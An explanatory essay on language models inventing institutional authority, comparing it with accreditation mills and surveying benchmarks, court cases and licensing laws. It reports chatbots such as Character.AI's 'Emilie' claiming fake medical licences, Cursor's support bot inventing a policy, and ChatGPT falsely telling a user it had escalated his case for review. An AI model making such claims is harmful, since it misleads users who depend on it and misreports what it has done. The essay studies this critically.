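# Fabricated institutional authority in language model outputs and the lessons of accreditation fraud

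## Accreditation, recognition and how language models are trained

Fabricated authority is a claim to institutional backing from an organisation, standard, credential or publication that does not exist. Sellers of fake degrees have made such claims for decades. Language models, the programs that generate the answers in chat assistants such as ChatGPT, now produce them too, usually without anyone intending fraud.

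ISMS Copilot, a vendor of AI software for security compliance, warns its customers about fabricated answers, using an example of its own: "ISO 27001 control A.15.3 requires quarterly penetration testing." ISO 27001 is a widely used information security standard, but its 2022 edition has no control A.15.3. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) recorded an actual case. They asked MiniMax-M3, a large Chinese model, how to use a package named @secure-io/sanitize to clean up text that visitors submit to a website. The model described the package as a lightweight library from Microsoft and supplied the command to install it, but no such package exists. Dasu and colleagues point out that the false attribution to Microsoft removes the reader's reason to look the package up.

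Most people, most of the time, need an institution to vouch for what they cannot judge themselves. A patient cannot examine a surgeon's training, and a parent cannot test the paint on a toy. Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after paying. People therefore decide based on who vouches for them, and the less they know, the more they rely on this. *Important Questions about "Diploma Mills" and "Accreditation Mills"* (2003), by the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), a private American body, makes this point about foreign students. They may know only that a college is "American" and have no way to tell whether it is a mill, a business that sells worthless degrees. Relying on institutions is sensible, but it only works if somebody can confirm that the institution exists and really did vouch.

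### From a degree to a public register

The United States never had a national ministry running its universities, and the states exercised differing degrees of control, so colleges came to vary widely in character and quality. According to the U.S. Department of Education, accreditation developed in response as a non-governmental way for educational institutions to evaluate one another. The Higher Education Act of 1965 then tied federal funding to accreditation. The Department's *Overview of Accreditation in the United States* explains that students can now receive federal grants and loans only at institutions accredited by an agency that the government recognises.

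Suppose an employer receives an application from someone with a bachelor's degree. The employer can first check the diploma by asking the university's registrar to confirm that it awarded the degree, but that confirmation means little if the university itself isn't credible.

An accreditor is a non-governmental organisation that reviews either whole institutions or single programmes. *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (Hegji, 2024), written for Congress, lists the curriculum, faculty, facilities, finances and administration among the things an accreditor examines. The university writes a long study of itself, a team from other universities visits, and the accreditor makes a decision. The process is repeated some years later. The employer sees only a line on the university's website naming the accreditor.

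Anyone can found an organisation and call it an accreditor, so another body has to vouch for it, a step called recognition. The Department of Education's *Federal Recognition Process for Accrediting Agencies* explains that the department reviews each agency at least every five years, with advice from the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity. An accreditor can also seek private recognition from CHEA. Both routes depend on the accreditor coming forward. CHEA notes that accreditation mills, which sell approval without real review, would struggle to pass the preliminary screening and therefore escape scrutiny altogether. The recognising bodies list the agencies that passed, but nobody keeps a complete list of fake accreditors.

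The chain ends with the Secretary of Education, a cabinet officer acting under a statute. The law also requires the Secretary to publish a list of the accreditors he or she considers reliable, as Norfolk State University tells its students. This kind of list is a register, meaning that someone other than the claimant maintains it and outsiders can use it to check the claim.

The Department's list of institutional accreditors includes the Accreditation Council for Education in Nutrition and Dietetics. The entry gives dates going back to 1974 and a scope that covers certain degree programmes in dietetics, internships for graduates, and courses for dietetic technicians. According to a note, only the internships may use this accreditation to qualify for federal student aid. An accreditor can therefore be genuine and recognised, yet still not support a particular claim that someone bases on its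 accreditation.

The employer in the example needs to look up both the school and its accreditor. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, advises people to find the school in College Navigator, a government database of colleges, and then to find the accreditor on the Department's own site. Some fake programmes claim accreditation from a real organisation that never gave it, which the employer can detect by checking the school's entry or finding that it has none. Others make up the accreditor, which the employer can detect by checking the Department's list.

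If the Department's list is up to date, an agency missing from it does not have the Department's recognition. The agency may still have CHEA's recognition, or be an honest newcomer that has not applied. Absence from most other registers is less conclusive.

### Journals and technical standards

Academic journals have a looser chain, with no government department at the end of it. In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists in the same field, who criticise it and recommend that the journal accept it, ask for changes or reject it. This usually happens in private, so readers have to trust the journal that it happened. Reviewers also don't reliably check every reference. Fortune (2026) reported, in an article on invented citations in medical research, that journals differ in how they verify references and only some check them with software.

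Indexing does for journals roughly what recognition does for accreditors. Databases such as Web of Science, Scopus and MEDLINE select the journals they cover, and a journal that gets in can advertise the fact. The company that owns Web of Science, Clarivate, also publishes the Journal Impact Factor, a measure of how often other work cites a journal's recent articles. For 2025 the calculation is:

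impact factor = (citations received in 2025 by what the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

If the articles a journal published in 2023 and 2024 number 200 and were cited 500 times in 2025, its impact factor for 2025 is 2.5. This average does not directly measure the quality of the journal's peer review. But impact factors have a single issuer, so a false claim is easy to expose by checking with that issuer. Predatory journals, which take authors' fees while misrepresenting how they operate, rely on authors not checking.

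No single index covers every real journal or article, so a failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated. Emilia Marcyk, who runs reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, told the public radio station WCMU (2026) that she cannot definitively prove that a reference does not exist, but she can name the place where a real article would appear and report that it is missing there. A successful search can also mislead. Google Scholar is a search engine that gathers its records automatically, including from the reference lists of other papers, and nobody vouches for what it returns. Information Today, a trade publisher for librarians, warns that invented citations turn up in it.

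Technical standards are simpler to look up. A standard is a document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, and its name contains almost everything needed to find it. For example, Standards New Zealand's *A constructive approach to AI* cites a standard on the vocabulary of artificial intelligence as ISO/IEC 22989:2022. The letters identify the issuing bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and are followed by the standard's number and the year of the edition. Drafts follow the same system. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a proposed amendment to this standard for comment under the reference ISO/IEC 22989:2022/DAM 1:2025, where DAM stands for draft amendment.

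Other issuers have their own series. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams list several standards that product designers use, including ASTM F963-23 for toys and NFPA 10 for portable fire extinguishers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's protocols as numbered documents called RFCs and has a catalogue page for each one. Under the IETF's *Reference Style Guidance*, authors include the address of that page when they cite an RFC.

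The numbers given to standards mean nothing to an outsider, which is a weakness of the system. IEC 61511 covers safety in the process industries, such as chemical plants, while IEC 61513 covers instruments and controls in nuclear power stations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on using language models to analyse hazards, includes both in a list of real standards. It instructs the model not to invent standards and to tag each one it cites as needing verification. IEC 61512 is also real and covers batch control, but a reader who saw that number in a report could not tell from it whether the standard existed, what it covered, or whether the writer had got a digit wrong. Looking up a standard in the free catalogue takes a minute and can often confirm that it exists, but not what it requires, because ISO and IEC sell most of their standards.

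### How a language model is made

A language model contains no counterpart to any of these chains. It begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its developers adjust in stages.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually followed and computes a penalty:

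penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this trillions of times. The model learns a great deal about the world in the process, because facts help to predict text. It also learns what references look like, such as that "ISO/IEC" tends to precede a five-digit number, a colon and a year. The penalty measures how well the model's predictions match the text and has no separate term for truth.

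A pretrained model continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers train it further, typically first on examples of good answers and then on its own graded answers. In the graded stage, the model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a general-purpose model applying written criteria. For some tasks, it can be an automatic check, such as running code to see if it works. Whatever the grader cannot or does not check has no reliable effect on the score, so the choice of grader matters greatly for invented sources.

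Researchers also use graders to run tests. Dasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, judge more than 6,000 responses. With each response, they gave it a note explaining why the request was impossible or, for solvable tasks, what a right answer looked like. In a sample of 138 verdicts, 94% agreed with human labels. Someone rating ordinary chat answers often has no such note and must judge from the answer's text alone.

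In some products, the model sends a search query, receives pages or database records, and writes its answer with that material in its input. Designs differ in how much control the model has over the references. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a strict design for academic search tools, in which the model may cite only by identifier. Ordinary software checks that the identifier belongs to a document the search retrieved, then inserts the full reference from the database. Because the model never writes out a title or an author, it has almost no chance to invent one, though it can still misreport what the document contains. Looser designs let the model write the reference itself, and a model with no search tool has only its parameters to draw on.

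### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is model output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. Definitions differ in detail. The standard textbook by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin describes a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", and *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) adopts this passage. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) stresses that the output looks plausible and, unlike a lie, is not intended to deceive. Shao also observes that web search improves accuracy but does not eliminate hallucinations.

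Not every mistake belongs under this heading. Dasu and colleagues offer a test for computer code, which asks whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing the things it refers to. An off-by-one fault in a sorting routine can be repaired this way, so it is an ordinary error. Debugging will not help if the program calls a library that nobody ever wrote.

Instead of fabricating an answer, a model can abstain by saying that it does not know something or cannot confirm that it exists. ChatGPT did both in a December 2024 conversation with Phil Harvey, who develops the image-metadata program ExifTool. Harvey was asking about an image-file standard he could not obtain, and he mistyped its number as ISO/IEC 32008-12. ChatGPT replied that it knew of no standard with that number and correctly suggested 23008-12. It also assured him repeatedly that the standard required no particular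 order for the entries in a certain part of the file. In *ChatGPT can't be trusted*, Harvey (2024) recounts that he eventually found a copy and read the opposite on page 29. When he quoted the sentence, ChatGPT immediately agreed and placed it in section 6.5.11.2, which Harvey says is far from where it appears.

To measure abstention, researchers need questions on which they already know a model should abstain. Jung and Gonen (2026) automatically generated more than 60,000 such questions for *PhantomBench*. They took real terms and names apart, recombined the pieces, and discarded any result that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. One of the remaining terms, "Methods in Intelligent Human", sounds like an academic conference, and Gemma 3-12B, a small Google model, failed to abstain when asked about it. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model does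 not abstain. The method assumes that a term absent from the collection does not exist, which is a reasonable inference at that scale but not a proof.

A model that claimed to know nothing would score perfectly on this kind of rate, so Dasu and colleagues paired their 270 impossible requests with 91 solvable ones that differed as little as possible, for instance by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. If a model warned that a package might not exist but wrote the code for it anyway, they counted that as a hallucination.

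## What counts as fabricated authority

A claim is fabricated authority if the thing it names does not exist or lacks the standing claimed for it, because the reader is then relying on backing that does not exist. This test settles most cases.

An institution has authority only for particular purposes. If a law school named the recognised dietetics accreditor as its own, the approval would be fabricated even though the accreditor is real.

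| Case | Does the named thing exist? | Does it have the standing claimed? | Example | Fabricated authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented body | No | No | A college names an accreditor that nobody ever founded | Yes |
| Real body without recognition | Yes | No | An accreditation mill presents itself as a recognised accreditor | Yes |
| Real body with an invented document, rule or spokesperson | The body does, the rest does not | No | "ISO 27001 control A.15.3" | Yes |
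| Real source that does not say what is claimed | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT's false account of what an image-file standard requires | No |

A misreported source passes both tests even though the claim is false. It makes sense to treat this as a separate problem, because a catalogue search won't expose it and somebody has to read the source.

The answers also depend on what counts as the "named thing." ISO 27001 exists but has no control A.15.3, so a claim that cites this control passes if one looks up the standard and fails if one looks up the control. A workable rule is to look up the most specific thing that the claim names or numbers. Under this rule, "ISO 27001 requires quarterly penetration testing" only misreports a real standard, but the same falsehood with an invented control number is fabricated authority. Though this distinction is awkward, the number gives the reader something to look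 up and a reason to think that somebody already has.

### What models invent

Models invent bodies, standards and frameworks, credentials, publications, and procedures.

When a model describes a body that does not exist, it matters who supplied the name. Jung and Gonen made up the conference-like name "Methods in Intelligent Human", and Gemma 3-12B responded as if the conference were real. Such an answer still counts as fabricated authority, because the definition concerns the claim, regardless of where the name came from. But a model that volunteers a non-existent institute to support its own advice goes further, because it supplies the name as well. A test that asks about made-up names does not measure how often that happens.

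Of the examples involving standards, control A.15.3 is a vendor's illustration rather than a recorded answer, and the standard that ChatGPT misreported to Harvey was real. Frameworks are harder to test than standards because anyone can coin one and no register lists them all, whereas a standard exists if its issuer published it. At most, one can check whether someone had described the framework under that name before the model mentioned it.

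A credential links a holder to an issuer, so it can be false because the issuer never granted it or because it belongs to someone else. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes "Dr. Jenna", a character on the role-playing site Talkie, which gave its Pennsylvania medical licence number as 12345. If an invented number happened to match a real doctor's licence, the chatbot would still have no claim to that licence.

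Invented publications have already reached courts and governments. In 2023 two New York lawyers had to explain a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT attributed to a real federal appeals court. In May 2026 Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt that South Africa had used AI to write a national AI policy, since withdrawn, and that the policy's citations were fake.

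A model fabricates a procedure when it falsely claims to have started one, such as a report to the company that runs it. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian, talked with ChatGPT for about three weeks and came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he realised he had not, he wanted OpenAI to know what its product had done, and ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the transcript, that ChatGPT had no way to escalate conversations.

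False escalation fits the definition less neatly than a fake licence, since ChatGPT was not citing OpenAI to support a fact. It still counts because the user relies on an institution. Someone who believes a safety team has the case may stop trying to reach one.

### Wrong references, coined frameworks and fiction

People often get references wrong, usually harmlessly. The perfect-debugger test that Dasu and colleagues use for code adapts well to references. If correcting a year, a digit or a misspelt surname leads to a work that supports the claim, the faulty reference still pointed to a real authority.

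The test is harder to apply when a model combines a real author, a real journal and a title that resembles several articles but matches none. A reader could ask a human writer which article they meant. With a language model, that question may have no answer, so the reader has to compare the reference with the nearest real work. If the reader would have to change most of the reference to match that work, it is fairer to call the reference invented.

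A model may also coin a framework and present it as its own. Suppose someone asks how to decide which suppliers to audit, and the model proposes scoring each supplier for cost, risk and delay, and names this the CRD Matrix. Whether or not the method is good, the model has claimed no backing for it. If the model adds that procurement departments widely use the CRD Matrix, it has claimed an acceptance that does not exist. A common intermediate case is a framework with a capitalized name and an acronym whose origin the model does not state. Readers may well think the framework is established, but the definition excludes this case because, strictly speaking, the model has claimed nothing about the framework's origin.

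Fiction is exempt for a different reason. A novelist who asks for the name of a sinister research institute wants one that does not exist, and nobody relies on the answer. The exemption depends on how the name is used, so the same name would become fabricated authority if the novelist's assistant later pasted it into a grant application.

### Does fabrication require intent?

In ordinary English, "fabricate" often implies intent, since people who fabricate evidence know what they are doing. Lying, on the usual philosophical definition, requires a speaker who believes a statement to be false and wants the hearer to believe it. Whether a language model has beliefs or wants in this sense is disputed, and Shao, as noted earlier, separates hallucinations from lies on this ground. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit"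 instead, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

The definition used here does not require intent. A patient who trusts a fake licence is in the same position whether a fraudster or a language model produced it, and checking the same register will expose the fake. Intent still matters for blame and remedies, because a fraudster, unlike a model making a mistake, has reasons to hide. Outsiders often cannot establish intent, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, discovered in 2026.

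A website called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. In a post that Techdirt republished, EFF's Josh Richman wrote that the group had tried the contacts listed on the site and received no reply. The site then ran a story quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director, Jared Cohen.

These are clearly cases of a real body with an invented spokesperson, but it is much less clear who or what invented them. Richman suspects AI, and the pattern is consistent with that, but he offers no evidence of how the site produced its articles, and he objects to the false quotations "whether or not they're using AI". A definition that required intent, or one limited to AI, could not classify the quotations until somebody found out how the site works. Without evidence of how the quotations were produced,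 though, nobody should count them as language model output.

### Invented company policies

Customer-support chatbots raise a different difficulty because the company has deployed them to speak for it. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that the program logged them out when they moved between computers. Cursor's support chatbot, Sam, told one user that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Some customers cancelled. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then said that the company had no such policy and that the answer had come from an AI support bot.

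Under the rule of looking up the most specific named thing, Air Canada's chatbot misreported a real policy, whereas Cursor's invented one, though people often mention the two cases together. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to Air Canada's actual bereavement policy, which ruled out claims made after the journey.

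The Air Canada chatbot may also not have been a language model. The British Columbia tribunal that decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024 noted that the airline had told it nothing about the nature of the chatbot. The conversation also took place around the time ChatGPT was released. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often language models make up policies.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is better evidence about institutional standing. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Customers can check an accreditor against a government list, but they can usually check a company's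 account of its own rules only by asking the company.

### "Emilie" and the Pennsylvania complaint

Character.AI is a platform where users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued its operator, Character Technologies, for the unlawful practice of medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. Emilie's profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

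The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration with the British medical regulator. The investigator asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, his home state, and it said yes and gave the number PS306189. According to the state, this is not a valid medical licence number there.

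The case is easy to judge on existence and standing. The State Board of Medicine is real, but the licence is not, and the law firm Cooley (2026) points out that Character Technologies does not hold one either. But the company calls the whole exchange fiction, which makes the case harder. It told NPR that its user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying", that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer saying so, and that further disclaimers warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice (Michigan Public, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026). The law firm Dechert (2026) summarises the legal argument that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

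This has some merit. The profile gives the user a role to play, and the investigator had created his own character for talking to others on the site. Many of the people behind those 45,500 interactions may have wanted only to act out a scene with a psychiatrist.

But the investigator asked about his own state, and the answer cited a licence that only a real board could issue. An actor who plays a doctor can recite a licence number without deceiving anyone, because the audience does not ask the actor about their own symptoms. When a user describes what could be a real illness and asks a question about the real world, the answer is better classed as fabricated authority, whether or not the page carries a disclaimer. Disclaimers affect how much blame the company deserves, but they may not get through to users. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she was not convinced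 that they do.

Pennsylvania's statute avoids most of this argument. Cooley lists four kinds of prohibited conduct: practising medicine without authority, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise, and otherwise holding oneself out as authorised. The firm concludes that claiming a licence may be enough, even if no one receives any care. The Pennsylvania Department of State's complaint quotes a passage under which the state does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The court must still decide whether a company "holds itself out" as a doctor when a character designed by one of its users does so.

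Other chatbot characters behaved as Emilie did. White, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA, repeated the exercise on other companion and role-playing sites, either choosing a ready-made doctor or writing a description to create one. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The comparison shows that the behaviour is avoidable, but White does not give the number of attempts per product, so it does not show how reliably the general assistants avoid it.

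The Replika character is the most informative of these. It first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it gave a licence number on request. In its defence, Kindroid told White that a model playing a physician produces plausible output to match the role, as it would a fictional case citation, and that it cannot query the medical board's registry. This explanation is a candid description of fabricated authority.

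No ruling in the Pennsylvania case had come to light by early December 2026. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12 to sell itself under court supervision. On October 14, 40 attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the notice refers to the Pennsylvania action and that the states want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys.

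The company has since named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at a little over $32 million in cash plus other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer intends to keep the platform running and has promised to maintain its safety standards, but the announcement contains no specific commitment about characters that claim to be doctors. The court is due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

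### Laws against implying a licence

Pennsylvania is relying on a medical statute that does not mention AI, but other states have laws that address it explicitly. California already prohibited people from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence. *Assembly Bill No. 489* (LegiScan, 2025), which the governor approved on October 11, 2025, extends those prohibitions to AI. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) explained before the bill passed that it applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. Because it includes functionality, the law covers what a chatbot tells a user in conversation as well as what the company prints on its website.

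Tennessee's narrower law prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals and took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho has a similar law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Delaware went further on titles with House Bill 191. Cooley reports that the bill bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as doctor or registered nurse, and from holding a licence to practise.

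That last provision simplifies enforcement. If no AI system can hold a licence, any AI system's claim to be licensed is false, and a regulator does not need to look up the licence number.

Laws against claiming a licence are easy to confuse with laws against providing the service. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Maine's law makes it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). A chatbot could break that law even if it described itself accurately. Ruder's list also includes Tennessee, although Orrick describes that state's law as a rule about how AI systems present themselves.

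Legislators have also begun to address the disclaimer defence. A New York bill, S7263A, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Dechert reports that the bill passed the state senate on May 26, 2026, and then went to the Assembly.

Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act in Congress in March 2026. According to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), it would bar companies from implying that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting, tax, payroll, finance or insurance. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce it, and individuals could sue. The bill would cover many more professions than the state laws do, but only one kind of fabricated authority, the false licence. A chatbot that claimed no licence but credited its advice to an imaginary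 medical society would not obviously violate the bill or the state laws.

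## How often language models invent authorities

Researchers have used three measures of how often language models fabricate authority. Some make up a name, ask a model about it, and count how often the model treats it as real. Others ask a model for references and count how many don't exist. Still others search published papers for references that nobody can find. The results range from under 1% to around 90%, mostly because the researchers counted different things and tested different models.

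### Made-up names in the question

PhantomBench, the test by Jung and Gonen that supplied the conference-like name "Methods in Intelligent Human", contains 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and the other 25,510 are mostly names of events, such as film festivals and elections.

Jung and Gonen invented terms by replacing half the words in real ones, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". They invented event names by combining a phrase that recurs within a category, such as "Methods in" among conferences, with a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human". The resulting names follow a field's naming conventions but don't refer to anything in it.

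They then searched their document collection for each candidate, in four patterns of capitalisation, and discarded 31,001 of 109,573. The collection stops in 2023, so the search could miss more recent names. They also had a Google model look up 2,260 of the remaining names on the web. It flagged 4.6% as existing, and removing those hardly changed the results.

For each name, Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing existed, what it was, when it happened or emerged, and where. Only the first question doesn't assume that the thing exists. They put questions about all the names to six small open models. On average, the models failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the questions about what it was.

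Conferences and legal terms are the categories closest to institutional authority. The table gives averages of the published rates for the six models, along with results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer Google model that Jung and Gonen tested on smaller samples.

| Invented names | Models | Failed to abstain when asked if it exists | Failed to abstain when asked what it means or is |
|---|---|---|---|
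| All 62,411 | Six small open models | 16.2% | 33.4% |
| 4,455 conferences | Six small open models | 15.3% | 31.3% |
| 725 legal terms | Six small open models | 20.6% | 41.0% |
| Sample of 1,060 terms | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Sample of 1,200 events, works and places | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely confirmed that an invented term existed, but it explained such terms about as readily as the small models explained invented legal terms. It also did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed to abstain 18.9% of the time when asked what an invented event, work or place was.

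The averages for the small models combine very different results. Across all the questions, Gemma 3-12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B only 7.3%. Llama's advantage comes partly from a general tendency to abstain, because the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones.

Larger models and models with specialist training did not reliably do better. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, results improved up to the 14-billion-parameter model and then got worse. When asked where an invented event or place was, that model failed to abstain 16.1% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter model failed to abstain 43.1% of the time. SaulLM, a model trained for legal work, failed to abstain on invented legal terms 89.7% of the time on average, compared with 63.8% for a general model.

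A model's answer can include invented information even when it abstains. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers closely and found false information about related things in 11 of them. When they asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", a model from Mistral answered that this was not a widely known incident. It then described a collision involving an airport shuttle train in Los Angeles, which the researchers marked as invented.

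These rates are more useful as a guide to how models treat obscure things than as an estimate of how often people meet fabricated authority in ordinary use, since few users will ever ask about "entermolecule chemistry". Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A model may therefore treat a small but genuine accreditor much like an invented one. Jung and Gonen tested the models without web search, and they noticed that chat products that search first often abstain, probably because the search finds nothing.

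An earlier test gives a better idea of how models respond to invented organisations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now old, on two kinds of made-up names. The first kind was 8,000 names of species and medicines, made by mixing parts of real ones. The second was 1,950 names of businesses, events and product brands that language models had invented and a web search could not find. One was a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

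All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines as real more often than invented businesses, events and brands. GPT-4o did so in 65.9% of answers about the first group and 18.7% of answers about the second. Averaged over the two groups, the rate ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1-405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. An institute is more like a business than a species, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to organisations, but an institute with a technical name may be harder to doubt than a shop.

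Llama 3.1-405B, which had the best score on this test, also declined to answer 56.8% of the questions in a companion test made up of questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined only 4.1%. A user asking Llama about a real organisation would therefore often have got no answer.

### References invented on request

In these tests the user supplies the false name, but a model asked for references has to supply the names itself. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search tools for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser told them to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, which may have pushed them to guess. Naser then searched three scholarly databases for 69,557 citations.

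Naser's main measure classed between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the models' citations as hallucinated, but these figures overestimate how often the models invented authorities. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the citations counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and it found that 71 were genuine papers.

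If 65 is the threshold instead, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models together drops from about 42% to about 17%. The lower figures fit the definition of fabricated authority better, because a real paper cited with a wrong year or a garbled title still exists. Even below 65, most citations gave distorted versions of real titles. Only 6% of the citations that Naser originally counted as hallucinated did not detectably resemble any indexed work.

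However, the study's overall rates may understate how often these models invent a reference when they have to recall one. Using the strict threshold, Naser reports that models fabricated 74.1% of citations when asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for foundational ones. Both are well above the 42% for the whole set, which presumably includes an easier task. In one part of the study, the models only had to choose five papers from a list in the prompt, and Naser may have counted those choices in the overall rates.

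The rates also varied by field. Under the strict threshold, the models fabricated 26.6% of citations on AI and 50.1% on structural engineering, which has a smaller presence on the open web. Naser cites a similar result by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. The model fabricated 6% of references for major depression but 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. People who consult a model about an obscure subject are less able to spot invented sources, and these results suggest they also receive more of them.

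Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Both changes are smaller under the looser threshold, but neither reverses. Naser tested only small and mid-priced models, so the results do not cover the developers' strongest ones.

Naser also infers that models invent citations only because users ask for them, but the experiment does not support this. In the control, the models explained the same topics without being asked for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. However, the instructions for the control said "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's message repeated this. The result shows only that the models followed the instruction, so it does not establish how often they volunteer an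 authority when nobody has mentioned sources, as MiniMax-M3 did when it credited Microsoft with a package that does not exist.

### Invented references in published papers

A researcher who gets an invented reference from a chatbot may notice and delete it. To find out how many invented references remain in papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026).

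A real reference can fail to match for reasons such as odd formatting or a source that no database covers. From 2020 to late 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the share of unmatched references was low and fairly stable. Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the later excess as invented. That excess grew most steeply from the middle of 2024.

| Archive | Papers examined | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
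|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
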